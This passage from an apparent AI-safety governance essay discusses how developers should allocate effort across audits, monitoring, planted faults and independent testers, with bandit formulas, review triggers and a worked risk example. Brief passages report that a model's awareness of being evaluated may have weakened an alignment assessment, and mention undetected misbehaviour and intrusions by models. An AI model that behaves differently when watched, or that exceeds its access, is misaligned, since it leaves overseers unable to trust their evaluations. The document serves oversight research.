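Here x̄ᵢ is the method's average result on a scale from 0 to 1, nᵢ is the number of times the organisation has tried it, and t is the total number of trials of all methods. The sum, called an upper confidence bound, is an optimistic estimate of how good the method might be. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as the method's results accumulate.

Suppose an established testing method has succeeded in 90 of 100 trials and a new one in 5 of 10. Their scores are 1.21 and 1.47, so the new method gets the next trial. If it continues to succeed half the time, the established method has the higher score again after ten more trials. While a method goes unused, its bonus rises slowly as the total number of trials grows, so the organisation eventually tries it again. This counters the hot stove effect, in which one bad result leads an organisation to abandon a method.

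Old results should get less weight when the system keeps changing. An organisation could multiply the weight of every past result by 0.9 each month, so a year-old result would count 28% as much as a new one. A method that produced one result a month would never have more than ten results' worth of evidence, however long its record, so its bonus would never disappear.

Auer and his co-authors proved that, if each method's success rate stays constant, the basic formula's average loss from not always using the best method shrinks towards zero over many trials. But that guarantee is of little use when a single failure is unacceptable. In the example, the new method failed five times in its ten extra trials. Missing five faults in a laboratory might delay work by a few days, but missing five attacks on a live system could be a disaster. An organisation should therefore use the formula to choose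 between testing methods, and keep its proven protections in place during the trials.

The formula is also unreliable when staff miss failures. Suppose a monitoring method fails 40% of the time and staff discover only half of those failures. The organisation records an 80% success rate when the true rate is 60%, and more trials make it more confident in the wrong figure. Discounting old results doesn't help, because the new ones contain the same error. Planting faults can help, because the organisers know when a method has missed one.

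A method's score should also reflect what it adds to the other methods. If managers count every fault a method finds, two methods that find the same faults will both score well. Counting only the faults that the favourite method missed would bring the formula closer to marginal risk reduction.

### Changes that reopen the allocation

Managers who are happy with their results have little reason to look at the budget again. They can avoid this problem by deciding, when they set the allocation, which events will force a review. Each event should correspond to an assumption behind the current division of effort, as in these examples:

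| Change | Possible trigger | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | A model gets the top score on every hacking test | Effort on containment during those tests |
| New use | Staff let AI agents work for days instead of hours | Reliance on tests with short sessions |
| New adversary | A well-funded group begins attacking the developer | Defences designed to stop amateurs |

The plan should also state who decides whether the event has happened and how soon the review must follow. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, contained related triggers. The company committed to repeating its dangerous-capability tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. These triggers led to more tests, but not to a review of how the company divided its effort among methods.

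The American nuclear industry has used preset triggers for much longer. An operator can change a plant without the regulator's advance approval unless the change meets one of several listed conditions, such as making an unanalysed type of accident possible. This lets engineers make routine changes quickly and lets the regulator concentrate on unusual ones.

The weakness is that the operator is the first to judge whether a trigger applies. At the San Onofre plant in California, the operator replaced the steam generators in 2010 and 2011 after concluding that the new design did not need full advance review. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never reopened. A full review might also have missed the flaw. Still, someone other than the people who would have to stop work should decide whether a trigger applies.

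Frequent reviews can use up the effort they are meant to redirect. If an organisation has ten triggers, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, at least one will go off in about 65% of quarters. Staff may then treat the reviews as a formality. With too few triggers, managers may miss a change they did not foresee, so they also need a fixed date to reconsider the whole allocation. Meeting a numerical threshold should not end that discussion, as it often did in the malaria campaign.

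### Testers who did not build the method

People who build a method tend to test it in the conditions they designed it for. An organisation can correct for this by giving part of its testing budget to people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the method. These testers need to choose their own tests, see the raw results and report to someone above the managers they are checking.

The US Navy set up a programme of this kind, called SUBSAFE, after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Safety staff and engineers with technical authority work separately from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and those managers cannot overrule them on safety requirements. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

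That record doesn't show how much independence contributed, because the Navy also tightened its rules on design, materials and record-keeping, and submarine technology improved. Still, the investigators of NASA's 2003 Columbia accident, which killed seven astronauts, found it persuasive. They used the Navy as a model when they recommended an independent technical authority for the Shuttle, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

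In its external review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about the sensitivity of its alignment assessment. METR thought the model's awareness that it was being evaluated might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that other similar behaviour remained undetected.

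A request from outsiders can be useful even before they begin their analysis. Anthropic's own search missed the fourth intrusion by its models, and the company found it after gathering transcripts to share with METR.

Independent testing takes time from the people who know the system best, since they have to explain it and provide access. But testing fails if the testers find a fault and do not report it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models this for AI audits, assuming that reviewers with little independence report 60% of the faults they catch and fully independent reviewers report them all. On those figures, an insider who catches 70% of faults reports 42% of the total, while an outsider who catches half reports 50%. The reporting rates are assumptions, so the model cannot show how large the difference is in practice.

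Outside testers may miss the same problems as the developer if they use the same tests, or an AI auditor from the same family as the model it checks. A manager choosing between two equally skilled teams should prefer the one whose tools and assumptions differ more from the developer's.

### Ten units under different rules

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between automated audits and live monitoring. There are 100 points of risk at the start. Short tasks account for 60, which only audits can reduce, and long tasks account for 40, which only monitoring can reduce. Each unit spent on a method removes 30% of the risk that remains in its own category. If the developer spends a units on audits and m on monitoring, the remaining risk is

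60 × 0.7ᵃ + 40 × 0.7ᵐ.

The developer does not know how the risk is divided between short and long tasks. All its past tests used short tasks, in which audits found every known fault and monitoring found nothing. If it follows this record, it gives all ten units of effort to audits. This removes almost all the risk in short tasks but leaves all 40 points in long ones.

Now suppose the developer spends one unit on planting faults, 80% of them in short tasks and 20% in long ones. It learns which faults each method can catch and assumes that real risk is split between short and long tasks in the same proportions. The best division of the other nine units then appears to be six for audits and three for monitoring. A developer that reserved two units for monitoring would not need to plant faults.

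| Rule | Audits | Monitoring | Planting faults | Risk left if long tasks carry 40 points | Risk left if long tasks carry 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the observed record | 10 | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| Follow the planted-fault results | 6 | 3 | 1 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| Reserve two units for monitoring | 8 | 2 | 0 | 23.1 | 6.6 |

With full knowledge, the developer would choose six units of audits and four of monitoring in the first case, which would leave 16.7 points. Dividing effort according to the planted-fault results comes closest to this, even though the exercise used one unit of effort and gave too little weight to long tasks.

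In the last column, long tasks carry only 2 of the 100 points, and the developer was right to follow its record. Following the planted faults now does harm because they greatly exaggerate the risk in long tasks. The reserve does only 1.8 points worse than the record, whereas it did 18.6 points better in the other case. If these were the only two possibilities, the reserve would be the better choice whenever the developer thought there was more than about a 9% chance that long tasks carried 40 points.

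The reserve also protects against a badly chosen set of planted faults. Suppose long tasks carry 40 points but every planted fault is in a short task. The developer would give all nine of its remaining units to audits and be left with 42.4 points, slightly more than if it had never run the exercise. If it reserved two of the nine for monitoring, it would be left with 24.5 points.

### When time is short

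A developer close to a release might want to skip these rules and put all its effort into its best method, which can be right if its budget is very small. In the example with 40 points in long tasks, the first unit of audits removes 18 points and the second removes 12.6, while the first unit of monitoring removes 12. A developer with only two units should therefore spend both on audits. It should spend a third on monitoring, because another unit of audits would remove only 8.8 points.

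The objection is also strong against methods that take a long time to develop. A new interpretability tool that will be ready in a year cannot protect a model due for release next month. A developer in a hurry can use its reserve on a method that already works elsewhere in the company. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could probably have extended its existing monitoring to cybersecurity tests much more quickly than it could have invented a new safeguard.

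The argument for concentrating on the best method is weakest when the developer chose that method using tests that left out important conditions. Lack of time does not make those results more reliable. If there is no time to test the missing conditions, the developer can keep the model out of them at first, for example by not allowing long autonomous tasks at release. The developer can then concentrate on its best method for the uses where it has good evidence that the method works.
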